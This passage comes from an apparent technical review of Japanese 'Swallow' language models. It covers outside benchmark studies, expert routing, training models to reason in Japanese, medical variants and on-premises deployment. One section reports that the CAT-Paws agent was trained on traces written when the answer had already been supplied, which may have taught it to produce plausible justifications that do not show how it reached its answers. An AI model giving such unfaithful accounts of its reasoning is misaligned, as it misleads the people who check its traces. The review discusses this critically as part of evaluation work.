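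The effect of language on the gap is less clear than the averages suggest. At 32B the gap is 6.3 points smaller in Japanese, but only about half of that reduction comes from higher Swallow scores. The rest comes from lower Qwen3 scores, partly because Qwen3 32B more often printed the variables when the question was in Japanese. At 8B the gap widens mainly because Qwen3 did better in Japanese, especially on the 100 problems in IndustryOR. Of the ten differences between Swallow's English and Japanese scores, only the 32B model's 8.9-point gain on MAMO is statistically significant.

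The paper may also have mismatched problems across languages. Swallow 32B reportedly solved 19% of the OptMATH problems in both languages, 30% only in Japanese and 23% only in English. Jinnai concludes that the two languages help the model solve different problems. But given accuracies of 42% in English and 45% in Japanese, a 19% overlap is what one would expect if success in one language were unrelated to success in the other, and some problems should be hard in any language. The reported shares also add up to 49% in Japanese, not 45%.

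### Reading Japanese aloud

Written Japanese does not fully specify its pronunciation. Depending on context, 米原発 can mean an American nuclear power plant (*bei-genpatsu*) or a departure from the town of Maibara (*maibara-hatsu*). Speech software therefore has to convert text into kana, the characters that represent sounds. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Grapheme-to-Phoneme Conversion* (Koriyama, 2026) compared more than 30 language models' conversions of 3,000 sentences with readings annotated by hand.

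The error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra kana divided by the number of kana in the correct reading. In parse mode, the model splits the sentence into words and gives a reading for each, and a program then applies regular pronunciation rules. In direct mode, the model produces the final pronunciation itself.

| Model | Parse mode: original | Parse mode: Swallow | Direct mode: original | Direct mode: Swallow |
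|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 17.07% | 9.30% | 32.46% | 21.59% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 10.33% | 5.74% | 24.56% | 17.53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.58% | 2.85% | 23.48% | 11.78% |

In parse mode, Swallow training cut the error rate by 44% to 57% for all three model families. The Swallow team did not use this task in its evaluations, so it could not have adjusted the training to the task. The consistent gains are good evidence that the training improves knowledge of Japanese beyond the official tests.

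The starting model still matters a great deal. The original gpt-oss-20b had an error rate of 7.95% in parse mode, lower than that of Qwen3 Swallow 32B. Alibaba's newer Qwen3.5 27B had a rate of 6.27% without Swallow training, and the older Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B did about as well as the much larger Qwen3 Swallow 32B, at 9.34%. All of these models made far more errors than OpenJTalk, a conventional program (1.03%). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest error rate of the language models, at 0.52%.

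Koriyama reports running the models with reasoning turned off or set to low, but does not explain how this worked for Qwen3 Swallow, which has no setting for turning reasoning off. The reasoning setting probably had little effect on the score, since the original Qwen3 32B scored about the same with reasoning (17.32%) as without it.

### Understanding verbs and social norms

*FrameBench* (Yano and Sasano, 2026) tests whether models can distinguish different meanings of the same verb. For example, a man walks out of a building in "He left the bank after talking with a friend", but quits his job in "He left the bank at the age of sixty". A typical question asks whether the first sentence, the second, both or neither describes someone quitting a job. GPT-5 wrote the Japanese questions from an expert-made database of verb meanings, one of the researchers revised them, and three native speakers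 checked them. The final Japanese test has 500 entries, each with two pairs of sentences.

The researchers let each model reason freely, then restricted its final output to a valid answer number. Unlike on JOR-Bench, a model therefore could not lose marks for badly formatted answers. The researchers used five versions of the prompt and showed each pair of sentences in both orders.

A separate test of frame identification uses the same verbs. The model reads the definitions of two possible meanings and chooses the one that fits the sentence. The table gives the Japanese scores for both tests and the Swallow Project's leaderboard scores for JamC-QA and MMLU-ProX (university subjects), which Yano and Sasano include for comparison. All models used reasoning.

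| Model | FrameBench | Frame identification | JamC-QA | MMLU-ProX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 85.0 | 69.0 | 40.1 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3 Swallow 8B | 84.0 | 78.8 | 46.9 | 70.8 |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 84.5 | 75.0 | 51.4 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 91.8 | 72.0 | 48.9 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.9 | 71.3 | 47.2 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3 Swallow 32B | 93.2 | 76.3 | 51.8 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 97.3 | 70.8 | 59.1 | 83.5 |
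| Gemma 4 31B | 99.1 | 73.8 | 68.6 | 84.1 |

On FrameBench, the Swallow models scored within a point of their Qwen3 counterparts. The 8B scores varied by several points with the wording of the prompt, so the difference means little. Yano and Sasano conclude that training on the target language does not necessarily improve this kind of understanding.

The frame identification results complicate that conclusion. Swallow 8B beat Qwen3 8B by 9.8 points and had the highest Japanese score of any model in the study, slightly ahead of GPT-5 (78.3). With 400 questions, the test has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the gain at 8B is probably real, but the 5-point gain at 32B is uncertain. Swallow's training may have helped it match Japanese sentences to written definitions, or Swallow may have made better use of the three worked examples in the prompt.

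On the leaderboard, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B both beat the larger Qwen3 Swallow 32B in university subjects and on questions about Japan. Swallow training added 4.6 points to Qwen3 32B's JamC-QA score, while Qwen3.5 27B, from Alibaba's next generation, scored 11.9 points higher than Qwen3 32B. At the smaller size, Swallow training added 6.8 points and the newer generation added 8.8.

In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai gave models a Japanese test of social norms, which asks whether an action is morally acceptable in each of 3,992 everyday situations. Swallow 8B scored 88.3% and Qwen3 8B 70.8%. On similar questions translated from an English-language dataset, Swallow led by only 3.0 points (75.9% to 72.9%), which suggests that it learned something specific to Japan. It also led on Jubaku, a Japanese test of cultural bias, by 97.9% to 92.9%. Jinnai warns that "parser choices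 can change benchmark conclusions", so part of these leads could come from how the software read the models' answers.

### GPT-OSS Swallow 20B with little room to reason

The only outside test of a GPT-OSS Swallow model seems to be a study of typing errors. People usually type Japanese in Latin letters, which software converts into Japanese characters, so one wrong key can turn a word into nonsense. Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, added such errors to 128 questions from each of three multiple-choice tests. They also scored the models on the original questions, as the table shows.

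| Test without typing errors | gpt-oss-20b | Swallow 20B, SFT | Swallow 20B, RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| JMMLU (academic subjects) | 88.3% | 85.9% | 78.9% |
| JCommonsenseQA (common sense) | 94.5% | 96.1% | 93.8% |
| JamC-QA (knowledge of Japan) | 29.7% | 53.1% | 38.3% |
| Average | 70.8% | 78.4% | 70.3% |

The version trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) answered 30 more JamC-QA questions correctly than gpt-oss-20b, well above the margin of error of about 16 questions (12 points). The finished version, which was also trained with reinforcement learning (RL), answered only 11 more than gpt-oss-20b. The finished model's official gain of 13.0 points on all 2,309 questions lies between these two results.

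The finished model probably scored poorly because its output was limited to 1,024 tokens. Reinforcement learning tends to lengthen reasoning traces, and a response cut off at the limit may contain no answer. The software could then take any option letter in the unfinished text as the answer. The original gpt-oss-20b may have had the same problem on JamC-QA, where it scored little better than the 25% expected from guessing. A user who must keep outputs short may therefore do better with the SFT version, although the developers recommend the RL one.

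Mibayashi and Ohshima found that replacing a few letters with wrong ones lowered the RL version's average score by 9.6 points, the original's by 9.3 and the SFT version's by 6.3. The RL version's score on common-sense questions fell from 93.8% to 68.0%, perhaps because it used more tokens trying to interpret the garbled words. The tests had so few questions that small changes in score mean little. For example, changing Latin letters and digits to their wider Japanese forms, which should not make a question easier, raised the RL version's JamC-QA score by 6.2 points.

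### How the results fit the official scores

Like the official results, the outside results indicate that Swallow training improves knowledge of Japan and its language. They also support the finding that it improves general understanding less, since there were near-ties on FrameBench, as on MMLU-ProX.

The outside results conflict with the developers' on programming. In the developers' tests, Qwen3 Swallow 8B beat Qwen3 8B on LiveCodeBench, and the 32B model had higher averages than its original in both languages. With OR-Tools, however, both Swallow models score lower than the original Qwen3 models on most of JOR-Bench. This is partly because the tasks differ. LiveCodeBench and JHumanEval specify exactly what a program must return and can be solved in standard Python, whereas JOR-Bench requires a particular library and often leaves the model to guess which number to print. The developers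 also allowed 32,000 output tokens, probably far more than Jinnai did.

Swallow may still have a real weakness. It got fewer answers right even when its programs avoided the known formatting and library errors, and the 32B version was compared with the model it was trained from. Repeating JOR-Bench with the recommended 32,768 tokens, and accepting either the variables or the total as an answer, would show how much of the gap remains.

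## Studies of expert routing and reasoning language

Because the weights are public, outsiders can also examine what Japanese training changed inside the models. Two 2026 studies examined Qwen3 Swallow. One recorded which experts processed Japanese text before and after the training. The other trained the 8B model to write its reasoning traces in Japanese and measured the resulting drawbacks.

### Where Japanese text goes in a mixture-of-experts model

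In each of Qwen3 30B-A3B's 48 layers, a router sends each token to eight of 128 experts. Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, asked whether routers treat less common languages differently from English. They mainly studied Hebrew, but also compared Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with the continually pre-trained version of Qwen3 Swallow 30B-A3B. They ran passages from TED talks and a translation benchmark through each model, once in English and once in Japanese, and counted the tokens each expert received.

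Their main measure is the entropy of each layer:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is expert i's share of the work. Suppose a layer has four experts. If each receives 25% of the tokens, the entropy is 2 bits, the highest possible value. If one receives 70% and the others 10% each, it falls to 1.36 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of experts, which is 4 in the first case and about 2.6 in the second. For 128 experts the maximum is 7 bits. The minimum is 3 bits, because even the narrowest router has to use eight experts.

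In most layers of the base model, the entropy for English and Hebrew is between 5.0 and 5.5 bits, equivalent to 32 to 45 equally busy experts. For Japanese, it is steady through the middle layers but drops sharply in the last ones. The base model therefore routes Japanese text mostly to a few experts just before it predicts the next token, which hardly happens with English. In the Swallow version, the entropy for Japanese stays stable through the last layers.

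Bar Joseph and colleagues suggest that the last layers turn meaning into the words of a particular language, and that the base model saw too little Japanese to develop varied routes through those layers. They describe Japanese as about as underrepresented as Hebrew, which is doubtful. About 5% of Common Crawl pages passed the Swallow team's first check for Japanese, and Hebrew is much rarer on the web. If a shortage of text were the only cause, the drop should be clearly milder for Japanese than for Hebrew, but they describe the two drops as similar. They acknowledge that the way the tokenizer splits Japanese text may also contribute.

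### Experts that serve both languages

The researchers also classified experts by language, using the index

s = (j − e) / (j + e)

where j is the average probability that the router gives an expert for Japanese tokens and e is the same for English. An expert with j = 0.012 and e = 0.009 has an index of 0.14. The researchers count an expert as shared if its index is between −0.1 and 0.1, which means that neither language's probability is more than about 22% above the other's.

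| Group | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | After Swallow's continual pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly Japanese | 25 | 23 |
| Mainly English | 36 | 20 |
| Shared | 67 | 85 |

The shared group grew by 18, almost entirely because the English group shrank by 16. These groups count expert numbers, and the paper averages the index for each number over all layers. But each layer has its own 128 experts, 6,144 in total, and expert 5 in one layer is unrelated to expert 5 in the next. A number that belongs to a strongly Japanese expert in some layers and a strongly English one in others could therefore count as shared. The table shows that the two languages' routing became more alike on average, but not how many experts changed roles.

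### Whether routing explains the scores

Bar Joseph and colleagues tested both models on seven tasks, and the Swallow version did better on five.

| Test | Base | Swallow | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| JamC-QA (knowledge of Japan) | 45.5 | 51.8 | +6.3 |
| English-to-Japanese translation | 17.7 | 24.0 | +6.3 |
| Japanese-to-English translation | 21.5 | 22.2 | +0.7 |
| Sentiment | 75.0 | 78.0 | +3.0 |
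| JCommonsenseQA | 92.0 | 95.0 | +3.0 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 79.1 | 75.8 | −3.3 |
| HellaSwag (likeliest next event) | 88.0 | 84.0 | −4.0 |
| Average | 59.8 | 61.5 | +1.7 |

The gain on JamC-QA is well above the 2.9-point margin of error. The sentiment, JCommonsenseQA and HellaSwag scores are whole numbers, so the researchers may have rounded them or used samples of 100 questions. With 100 questions, each change would amount to three or four questions. The researchers list HellaSwag among the Japanese tests, but they ran it with the Swallow team's software, where it is an English test. If the HellaSwag loss is real, it is probably a small loss of English ability.

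The paper attributes the gains in knowledge and translation to the new routing, but none of its experiments changes the routing alone, and the results from the dense models are evidence against this explanation. In the ten-condition study, continual pre-training brought almost the same gains on JamC-QA and translation into Japanese to Qwen3-8B-Base, which has no experts or router. Learning facts and vocabulary from Japanese text is enough to explain the gains in both models.

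The researchers' own Hebrew results also suggest that more even routing does not guarantee more local knowledge. After they trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on a mixture of 60% Hebrew and 40% English, the shared group rose from 56 to 87, slightly above Swallow's 85, but the model's score on questions about Israel fell from 61.0 to 58.1.

The training method may also explain some of the change in routing. Developers often add a loss term that rewards a model for spreading tokens evenly over its experts. When Bar Joseph and colleagues removed this term from their Hebrew training, the routing stayed closer to the base model's. With the term at a commonly used strength, the loss jumped early in training and recovered slowly, so they chose a tenth of that strength. If the Swallow team used a similar term, it would have encouraged more even routing in addition to any effect of the Japanese text.

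### The comparison with a fine-tuned model

The study includes a third model, Shisa-Qwen3-30B, which the company Shisa.AI fine-tuned from the same base without continual pre-training. Its entropy for Japanese was slightly higher than the base model's in the middle layers but almost identical in the last layers. The researchers take this as evidence that continual pre-training corrects the crowding and fine-tuning alone does not.

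The comparison can't isolate the effect of the kind of training, because the two models came from different developers who used different data and settings. Swallow's continual pre-training used far more text than fine-tuning normally does, and that text included prompts and responses like those in a fine-tuning set. The amount of text may therefore matter more than whether the stage is called pre-training or fine-tuning. It is also unclear whether Shisa's model had only fine-tuning. The paper's reference gives it a version name ending in "dpo" (direct preference optimization, a method of training on preferences), while the web address contains "sft" (supervised fine-tuning).

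The benchmark comparison also used a different baseline, Alibaba's post-trained Qwen3-30B-A3B. The researchers had given Swallow only one of the four tests. Shisa's model scored 8.5 points higher than the baseline on Japanese science questions and 9.3 points lower on Japanese school mathematics. Alibaba's post-training may have been better at mathematics, so the lower mathematics score may be unrelated to routing.

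A fairer experiment would train two copies of the base model on the same number of Japanese tokens, one on web text and the other on chats. A simpler first step would be to measure the routing of Swallow's fine-tuned and finished versions, which are also public. The study covers only the version from the first stage, so it doesn't show whether the more even routing survives fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

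### The language of the traces

Because the Swallow models learned from English traces, a user who asks in Japanese may get a trace they can't read. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai measured how often Japanese appears in the traces of Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 Swallow 8B and CAT-Thinking, the model Jinnai trained from Swallow 8B to reason in Japanese. The table gives the percentage of traces with at least one hiragana character.

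| Test | Language of the problems | Qwen3 8B | Swallow 8B | CAT-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026, GPQA, PolyMath, MBPP | English | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| HumanEval | English | 0 | 25 | 100 |
| PolyMath | Japanese | 33 | 53 | 100 |
| JHumanEval | Japanese | 43 | 61 | 100 |
| GPQA | Japanese | 34 | 73 | 100 |

An English trace passes the threshold of one hiragana character if it quotes a phrase from a Japanese question, so Swallow's 73% on Japanese GPQA does not mean that the model usually reasons in Japanese. The model card for CyberAgent's *CAT Thinking 8B* describes the traces of both comparison models as English. The 25% on HumanEval may have a similar cause, since the sample prompt in Jinnai's appendix adds a Japanese instruction to the English problem. The measure is less misleading for CAT-Thinking because its sample traces are entirely in Japanese.

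### Training Swallow to reason in Japanese

Jinnai first fine-tuned three models briefly on Japanese traces. The finished Swallow 8B predicted these traces better than either its continually pre-trained version or Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, so Jinnai chose it as the starting model for the three training steps that followed.

The warm start was supervised fine-tuning on mathematics and programming problems from Swallow-Nemotron-Post-Training-Dataset-v1. The English traces were translated into Japanese by a language model, which was gpt-oss-120b according to the paper but CyberAgent's CAT-Translate-7b according to the model card. Jinnai stopped the fine-tuning early so that the model would learn the format and language but develop its own way of reasoning later.

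Reinforcement learning with GRPO followed, first with a permissive reward. The model earned separate credit for marking off its reasoning trace correctly, writing it in Japanese and answering correctly. Suppose each is worth one point and the model writes four responses to a problem. All four have the right format and a wrong answer, but only one has a trace in Japanese. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 2, which gives the Japanese response an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. The model can therefore learn to reason in Japanese from a problem it can't solve. If a response had to meet all three criteria to earn a reward, all four would get zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

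The warm start mattered for the same reason. It kept the share of batches in which all rewards were equal below 7% during this stage, compared with an average of 58% without it.

The last step used a strict reward, which required both the exact answer format and a correct answer. The average reward was negative at first but then recovered. It started negative because the new rule rejected responses that the old one had accepted. In this step, Jinnai also added general Japanese instructions to the training problems so that the model would not adapt only to mathematics and code.

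### Whether Japanese pre-training is necessary

The Swallow model reached 100% Japanese traces within a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Jinnai gave Qwen3 8B the same warm start and permissive reward, but only 6 of 192 traces (3.1%) contained Japanese after 4,000 steps, and the count was unchanged after 15,000. Jinnai concludes that Japanese continual pre-training and the language reward are "jointly necessary".

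The contrast is too large to be due to chance, but the two models differ in much more than their training on Japanese text. The paper describes Swallow as Qwen3 8B with further pre-training, but Swallow started from the base model and never went through Alibaba's post-training. Alibaba's version may have a stronger tendency to reason in English, which would be harder to change with a brief warm start.

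Swallow also had an advantage with the warm-start data. The Swallow Project had already trained the model on this dataset, so it had probably seen many of the problems with their English traces. It mainly had to learn to express familiar reasoning in Japanese, while the material was new to Qwen3 8B. In Jinnai's first comparison, the finished Swallow model learned the Japanese traces more easily than its continually pre-trained version, although both had trained on the same Japanese text. This also suggests that Japanese pre-training is not the only factor.

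Qwen3 8B wrote Japanese traces when a problem told it to explain its work in Japanese, but it almost never did so unprompted. If every trace for a problem is in English, they all get the same language reward, so the reward has no effect, whether training runs for 4,000 steps or 15,000. A longer warm start might have produced enough Japanese traces for the reward to work.

The result shows that Swallow 8B is a much easier starting point for training a model to reason in Japanese with this recipe, but not that Japanese pre-training is necessary. To test that, a developer could continue the warm start for Qwen3 8B until some of its traces for ordinary problems were in Japanese before starting reinforcement learning. A more expensive test would repeat the Swallow recipe with English web text in place of Japanese.

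### What reasoning in Japanese costs

CAT-Thinking roughly matched Qwen3 8B and Swallow 8B on most English tests of science, mathematics and programming. It fell behind on the Japanese versions of GPQA and PolyMath, even though Japanese reasoning might have been expected to help there. Jinnai suspects this is because most of the training problems were in English, although the reasoning traces were in Japanese. He concludes that models reasoning in English remain stronger overall.

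The tests may understate the difference, because their limit of 4,096 output tokens probably cut off more of the other models' responses than of CAT-Thinking's. On one biology question, CAT-Thinking's trace had 1,646 characters and Qwen3's had 11,963, though the difference in content is less than sevenfold because a Japanese character carries more information than a Latin letter.

CAT-Thinking also scored lower than Swallow on tests of cultural judgement. It scored 86.7% on the test of everyday Japanese morality, 1.6 points below Swallow, and 72.2% on the similar questions translated from English, 3.7 points below. The largest gap was on Jubaku, the test of cultural bias, where it scored 85.8%, 12.1 points below Swallow and 7.1 below Qwen3. Reasoning in Japanese did not make the model better at judging Japanese situations, although it remained far ahead of Qwen3 on everyday morality.

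Jinnai attributes these losses to forgetting, because the extra training consisted mostly of mathematics, code and logic. If so, the training data caused the losses, and they would also have occurred with English traces. The study does not include a version of Swallow that went through the same steps with a reward for English reasoning, which would be needed to measure how much the reasoning language itself reduces performance.

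### A request for permission

CAT-Thinking begins most of its traces by asking whether it is allowed to solve the problem. A typical opening is 済みの問題を解くことは許可されていますか?, roughly "Am I permitted to solve the finished problem?", which is just as strange in Japanese. Jinnai found such a question at the start of 643 of 758 traces (84.8%). The rate was 100% on AIME and MBPP and 99.6% on GPQA, but only 31% on HumanEval. In the published examples, the model usually answers "yes", notes that the problem belongs to no prohibited category, and starts work.

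Jinnai's explanation is that the permissive stage gave no reward for traces of fewer than ten tokens, and that the question was an easy way to reach that length. According to the model card, however, the phrase arose in the second, strict stage. The length rule is not a convincing explanation in either case, since the published traces run to hundreds of characters. Any other sentence would also have added length, so the rule doesn't explain why this one was about permission. The teacher, gpt-oss, may be a better explanation, because its traces often include a check on whether a request is allowed. The warm start could have passed on this habit in translation, and reinforcement learning could then have exaggerated it because the phrase appeared in many successful responses.

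The phrase also affects Jinnai's logit lens results. The logit lens converts a model's internal state after each layer into the token it would predict at that point. Jinnai applied it to the first token of each trace. The predictions for Swallow and CAT-Thinking were similar through most layers, but in the last few, Swallow's shifted to English and CAT-Thinking's to non-English tokens. The measure can't separate Japanese from Chinese, because the two share many characters.

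Jinnai takes the result as a sign that Japanese reasoning is more than a surface effect. But on GPQA and AIME, the first token of CAT-Thinking's trace is almost always the start of the stock phrase, so the method mainly shows how the model produces that phrase. Applying it to tokens from the middle of a trace would reveal more about the reasoning.

### CAT-Paws, an agent that reasons in Japanese

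Jinnai also trained CAT-Paws, a version of the model for agent work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps by running commands and calling other software. CyberAgent's *CAT Paws 8B* compares it with Qwen3 8B on simulated customer service for a telephone company, with another language model playing the customer. With GLM-4.7 as the customer, CAT-Paws scored 19.6 in Japanese and Qwen3 scored 16.8. Their English scores were nearly equal (20.7 and 20.4). With Qwen3.6 27B as the customer, the Japanese scores fell to 12.9 and 7.8, so changing the customer affected them more than changing the model did.

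Swallow 8B was not tested on these tasks, so the scores don't show whether Japanese reasoning helped. The Swallow team had not trained its model to use tools, and the agent training alone could account for the results. On ordinary single-turn problems, CAT-Paws did worse than the other three models, often calling tools that did not exist or asking the user for clarification. CyberAgent recommends CAT-Thinking for single-turn problems.

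### What users can learn from a readable trace

A trace in Japanese lets people who don't read English check a model's argument. In one sample problem, a customs officer inspects two containers with five cars each. More containers arrive the next day, and the port then has 30 cars. In its trace, CAT-Thinking calculates 2 × 5 = 10 and then (30 − 10) ÷ 5 = 4 new containers. A reader can check each step and would notice if the model had left out the first day's cars. Developers can also use traces to find out whether a wrong answer came from a misread question, a factual error or an arithmetic mistake.

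The traces can be unpleasant to read. In the container problem, more than half of the trace comes after the answer has been found and is about whether to put the number in a box and whether to add a sentence in Japanese. CyberAgent calls the Japanese unnatural and warns that the model often gets stuck repeating itself. Many users may be better off with a machine translation of an English trace, which adds a step and can introduce errors but doesn't change the model's accuracy.

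In either language, a reasoning trace does not necessarily show how the model arrived at its answer. To train CAT-Paws, for example, Jinnai needed Japanese traces that led to correct tool calls, so the prompts included the right answer and told the model to respond on its own judgement. The resulting traces appeared to work towards the answer and did not mention that the prompt had supplied it. Jinnai trained CAT-Paws on 5,000 of these examples, which may have taught it to write plausible justifications for answers it already had.

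The biology question mentioned above shows a different problem, which is that a correct answer can follow faulty reasoning. The question is where certain signals disappear when a laboratory adds a second fixative. CAT-Thinking's trace reverses this and considers signals missing with the first fixative alone. It also suggests that the second fixative cuts the connections between proteins, when its purpose is to create them. The model may have guessed the answer from the four options, or relied on an association that the trace does not express. Checking only the answer or only the trace could therefore mislead a reader about the other.

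Researchers can test whether a model depends on its reasoning trace by cutting the trace short or inserting an error and checking whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably did not need that part of the trace. Jinnai cautions that traces do not reflect the underlying computation but reports no such test for CAT-Thinking, and Swallow LLM describes none for Qwen3 Swallow.

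## Use, derived models and safety limits

Most documented uses of the Swallow models are in research. No bank, hospital or public office seems to have reported using one in daily work, although a software company plans to sell GPT-OSS Swallow to such customers. Nobody appears to have published a test of how the released models respond to harmful requests.

Download counts give a rough idea of interest. On 29 April 2026, Swallow LLM's page for the finished GPT-OSS Swallow 20B showed 3,251 downloads over the previous month. A compressed version for Apple computers, tocchitocchi's *GPT OSS Swallow 20B RL v0.1 6bit mlx*, had 113 on 15 June. These figures count requests for files rather than users, so an automated test system that fetches a model many times can add more to the count than a company that downloads it once and runs it for years.

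### FIXER's plan for offices that avoid the cloud

FIXER, a Tokyo company, sells a generative AI service called GaiXer. In November 2025, it announced a version that runs on Lenovo's ThinkStation PGX, a workstation that fits in one hand (FIXER, 2025). This version was intended for local governments, hospitals and companies that restrict cloud use. FIXER began taking orders for an on-premises product, Sovereign GaiXer, in April 2026, according to the news aggregator Washinmura's *Official Order Acceptance Begins for Domestic Generative AI Platform "Sovereign GaiXer"* (2026).

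The Swallow models became part of the plan a month later. Washinmura's *FIXER Partners with Institute of Science Tokyo* (2026) summarises FIXER's 12 May press release announcing joint research with Okazaki's laboratory. The partners want to build GPT-OSS Swallow into Sovereign GaiXer for finance, healthcare and public services.

So far this is only an announcement. FIXER does not seem to have published accuracy or speed figures, or named a customer that uses the Swallow model. The hardware looks adequate, since the ThinkStation PGX's 128 GB of memory is enough for the 4-bit version of the 120B model, though not for the standard weights.

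### Medical versions

The Institute of Science Tokyo team built four medical models, including Medical Qwen3 Swallow 8B, to cover every released size except the 20B. The work was part of a ten-member project funded by NEDO. According to ABCI, the project's goal was a model that hospitals could use without sending patient data outside.

Sakura Internet's *医療現場の事務作業を支援する高性能な日本語LLMを開発しました* (2026), the project's press release of 28 May, reports a top score of 90.8% on questions from past exams for medical specialists. A University of Tokyo model based on the much larger GLM-4.7 achieved that score with access to reference documents. The table shows scores without such documents. Its figure for the original gpt-oss-120b is calculated from the 5.2-point gain that the release reports for the University of Tokyo's version.

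| Model | Specialist exams |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.5% |
| University of Tokyo's medical gpt-oss-120b | 81.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, original | 75.9% |
| Medical GPT-OSS Swallow 120B | 74.6% |
| Medical Qwen3 Swallow 30B-A3B | 68.9% |
| AscleLM1-30B-A10B, trained from scratch | 65.3% |
| Medical Qwen3 Swallow 32B | 58.9% |
| Medical Qwen3 Swallow 8B | 53.5% |
| AscleLM1-10B, trained from scratch | 41.5% |

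The medical Swallow 120B scored 1.3 points below the original gpt-oss-120b, despite further training on Japanese and medical text. The difference may be due to chance or different test settings, but there is no sign of a gain. The University of Tokyo trained gpt-oss-120b directly on medical material. Its model did better on the exams but lost 7.7 points on a test of Japanese clinical guidelines, so a higher exam score does not guarantee better advice. The release includes no guideline scores for the Swallow models.

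The medical 8B and 30B-A3B scored higher than the models of similar size that the University of Tokyo had trained from scratch, but the medical 32B scored 6.4 points below the university's 30B model. This is odd because the general Qwen3 Swallow 32B scores higher than the general 30B-A3B on the Swallow team's tests, yet the medical 32B trails the medical 30B-A3B by 10 points.

The model cards' scores on eight other medical tests are hard to reconcile with the exam results. The figures below come from the Swallow Project for the two 8B models, from tokyotech-llm's *Medical Qwen3 Swallow 30B A3B* for the general 30B-A3B, and from tokyotech-llm's *Medical-GPT-OSS-Swallow-120B* for the largest model. Tokyotech-llm is the team's Hugging Face account.

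| Test | Swallow 8B | Medical 8B | Swallow 30B-A3B | Medical 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IgakuQA | 65.9 | 70.9 | 76.8 | 70.5 |
| JJSIMQA | 58.9 | 71.0 | 69.9 | 66.6 |
| JMMLU Medical | 70.2 | 70.4 | 76.1 | 70.2 |
| MMLU Medical JP | 72.2 | 72.5 | 78.2 | 73.2 |
| MedMCQA JP | 51.0 | 54.6 | 57.8 | 52.3 |
| MedQA JP | 50.6 | 55.2 | 61.6 | 51.2 |
| JUSMLEQA JP | 56.4 | 58.9 | 68.1 | 55.8 |
| YakugakuQA | 59.0 | 64.1 | 67.6 | 60.3 |

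Medical training raised the 8B model's average by 4.2 points, with the largest gain on JJSIMQA and almost none on the two MMLU sets. The medical 8B beats the medical 120B on seven of the eight tests but trails it by 21 points on the specialist exams. Even the general 30B-A3B beats the medical 120B on all eight.

A model fifteen times as large should not do worse on questions that depend so much on knowledge. The evaluation may have cut off the 120B model's answers or failed to parse them, since gpt-oss uses its own output format. The medical training may also have damaged the model. A score from before that training would help separate these explanations, but the 120B model card doesn't give one. Until someone runs all the models under the same settings, the 120B scores are a poor basis for choosing that model.

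The project also tested models on hospital paperwork. Nine specialists rated discharge summaries by one of its further-trained models at 4.748 out of 5, 0.06 below GPT-5.2. Sakura Internet does not name that model, so the result can't be credited to Swallow. The Swallow team offers its medical models for research only and warns that they have not been validated as medical devices. Early interest was low, with 10 downloads of the 8B version in the month before 24 June 2026. Featherless AI's *Medical Qwen3 Swallow 32B* dates the 32B version to 10 June.

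### Questions about river engineering standards

In *Suppressing Domain-Specific Hallucination in Construction LLMs*, Yasuno (2026) used GPT-OSS Swallow 20B to answer 100 questions about Japan's technical standards for rivers, dams and sediment control. Everything ran on one workstation with a 16 GB consumer GPU.

Yasuno compared three systems. The first was the finished 20B model on its own, in a third-party 4-bit version. The second was the same model supplied with relevant entries from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts such as which calculations a type of dam requires. The third was an older 8B model, Llama 3 Swallow, fine-tuned on 715 questions and answers that the 20B model generated from the graph. Another language model, Qwen2.5-14B, graded each answer from 0 to 3.

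| System | Average score | Full marks | Score of 0 or 1 | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS Swallow 20B | 2.29 | 60% | 28% | 42.2 |
| GPT-OSS Swallow 20B with knowledge graph | 2.62 | 77% | 13% | 31.1 |
| Llama 3 Swallow 8B, fine-tuned | 2.92 | 92% | 0% | 14.2 |

Yasuno concludes that specialised training matters more than size. The fine-tuning took 28.5 minutes, so even a small office could repeat it for its own documents.

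However, the setup put the 20B model at a disadvantage. The standard interface of Ollama, which ran the model, returned empty replies, so Yasuno wrote the prompt format by hand. The prompt ended with the marker that opens the final answer, which appears to make the model skip its reasoning trace. The temperature was 0.2, below the recommended 0.6. In three answers, the model got stuck repeating a short phrase despite a repetition penalty. Half of the answers took 43.5 to 43.9 seconds, which suggests that many reached the same length limit.

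The grading is also weak. Yasuno describes giving the judge, a 14B model, a scoring rubric but no reference answers or text from the standards. A model of that size may be unable to recognise the correct figures and could reward an answer for sounding specific. The study did not test the original gpt-oss-20b, so there is no baseline for measuring what Swallow training added. It does show that the 20B model runs on inexpensive hardware, and that an organisation can easily lose the model's reasoning by choosing the wrong prompt format.

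*What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026) uses the fine-tuned 20B model and two older Swallow models to study how language models relate to brain activity in conversation. Such research needs the model weights because commercial services generally do not provide access to a model's internal states.

### What local use demands

The main reasons to run a model locally are confidentiality and control. A hospital that does so keeps patient records in-house, and it can fine-tune the model and decide when to change it. A cloud provider may retire a version that a customer has already tested.

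In return, the user's own staff, rather than a provider, have to set up the server, control who can use it, install security updates and watch for failures like Yasuno's empty replies. The example command for the medical 120B model uses eight GPUs, although the standard weights should fit on fewer.

Some privacy risks remain even when data stays on the premises. A reasoning trace may repeat details from a patient's record, so stored traces need the same protection as the record. A model fine-tuned on confidential documents may also memorise passages and reproduce them for staff who are not authorised to see them.

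### Uses outside the training

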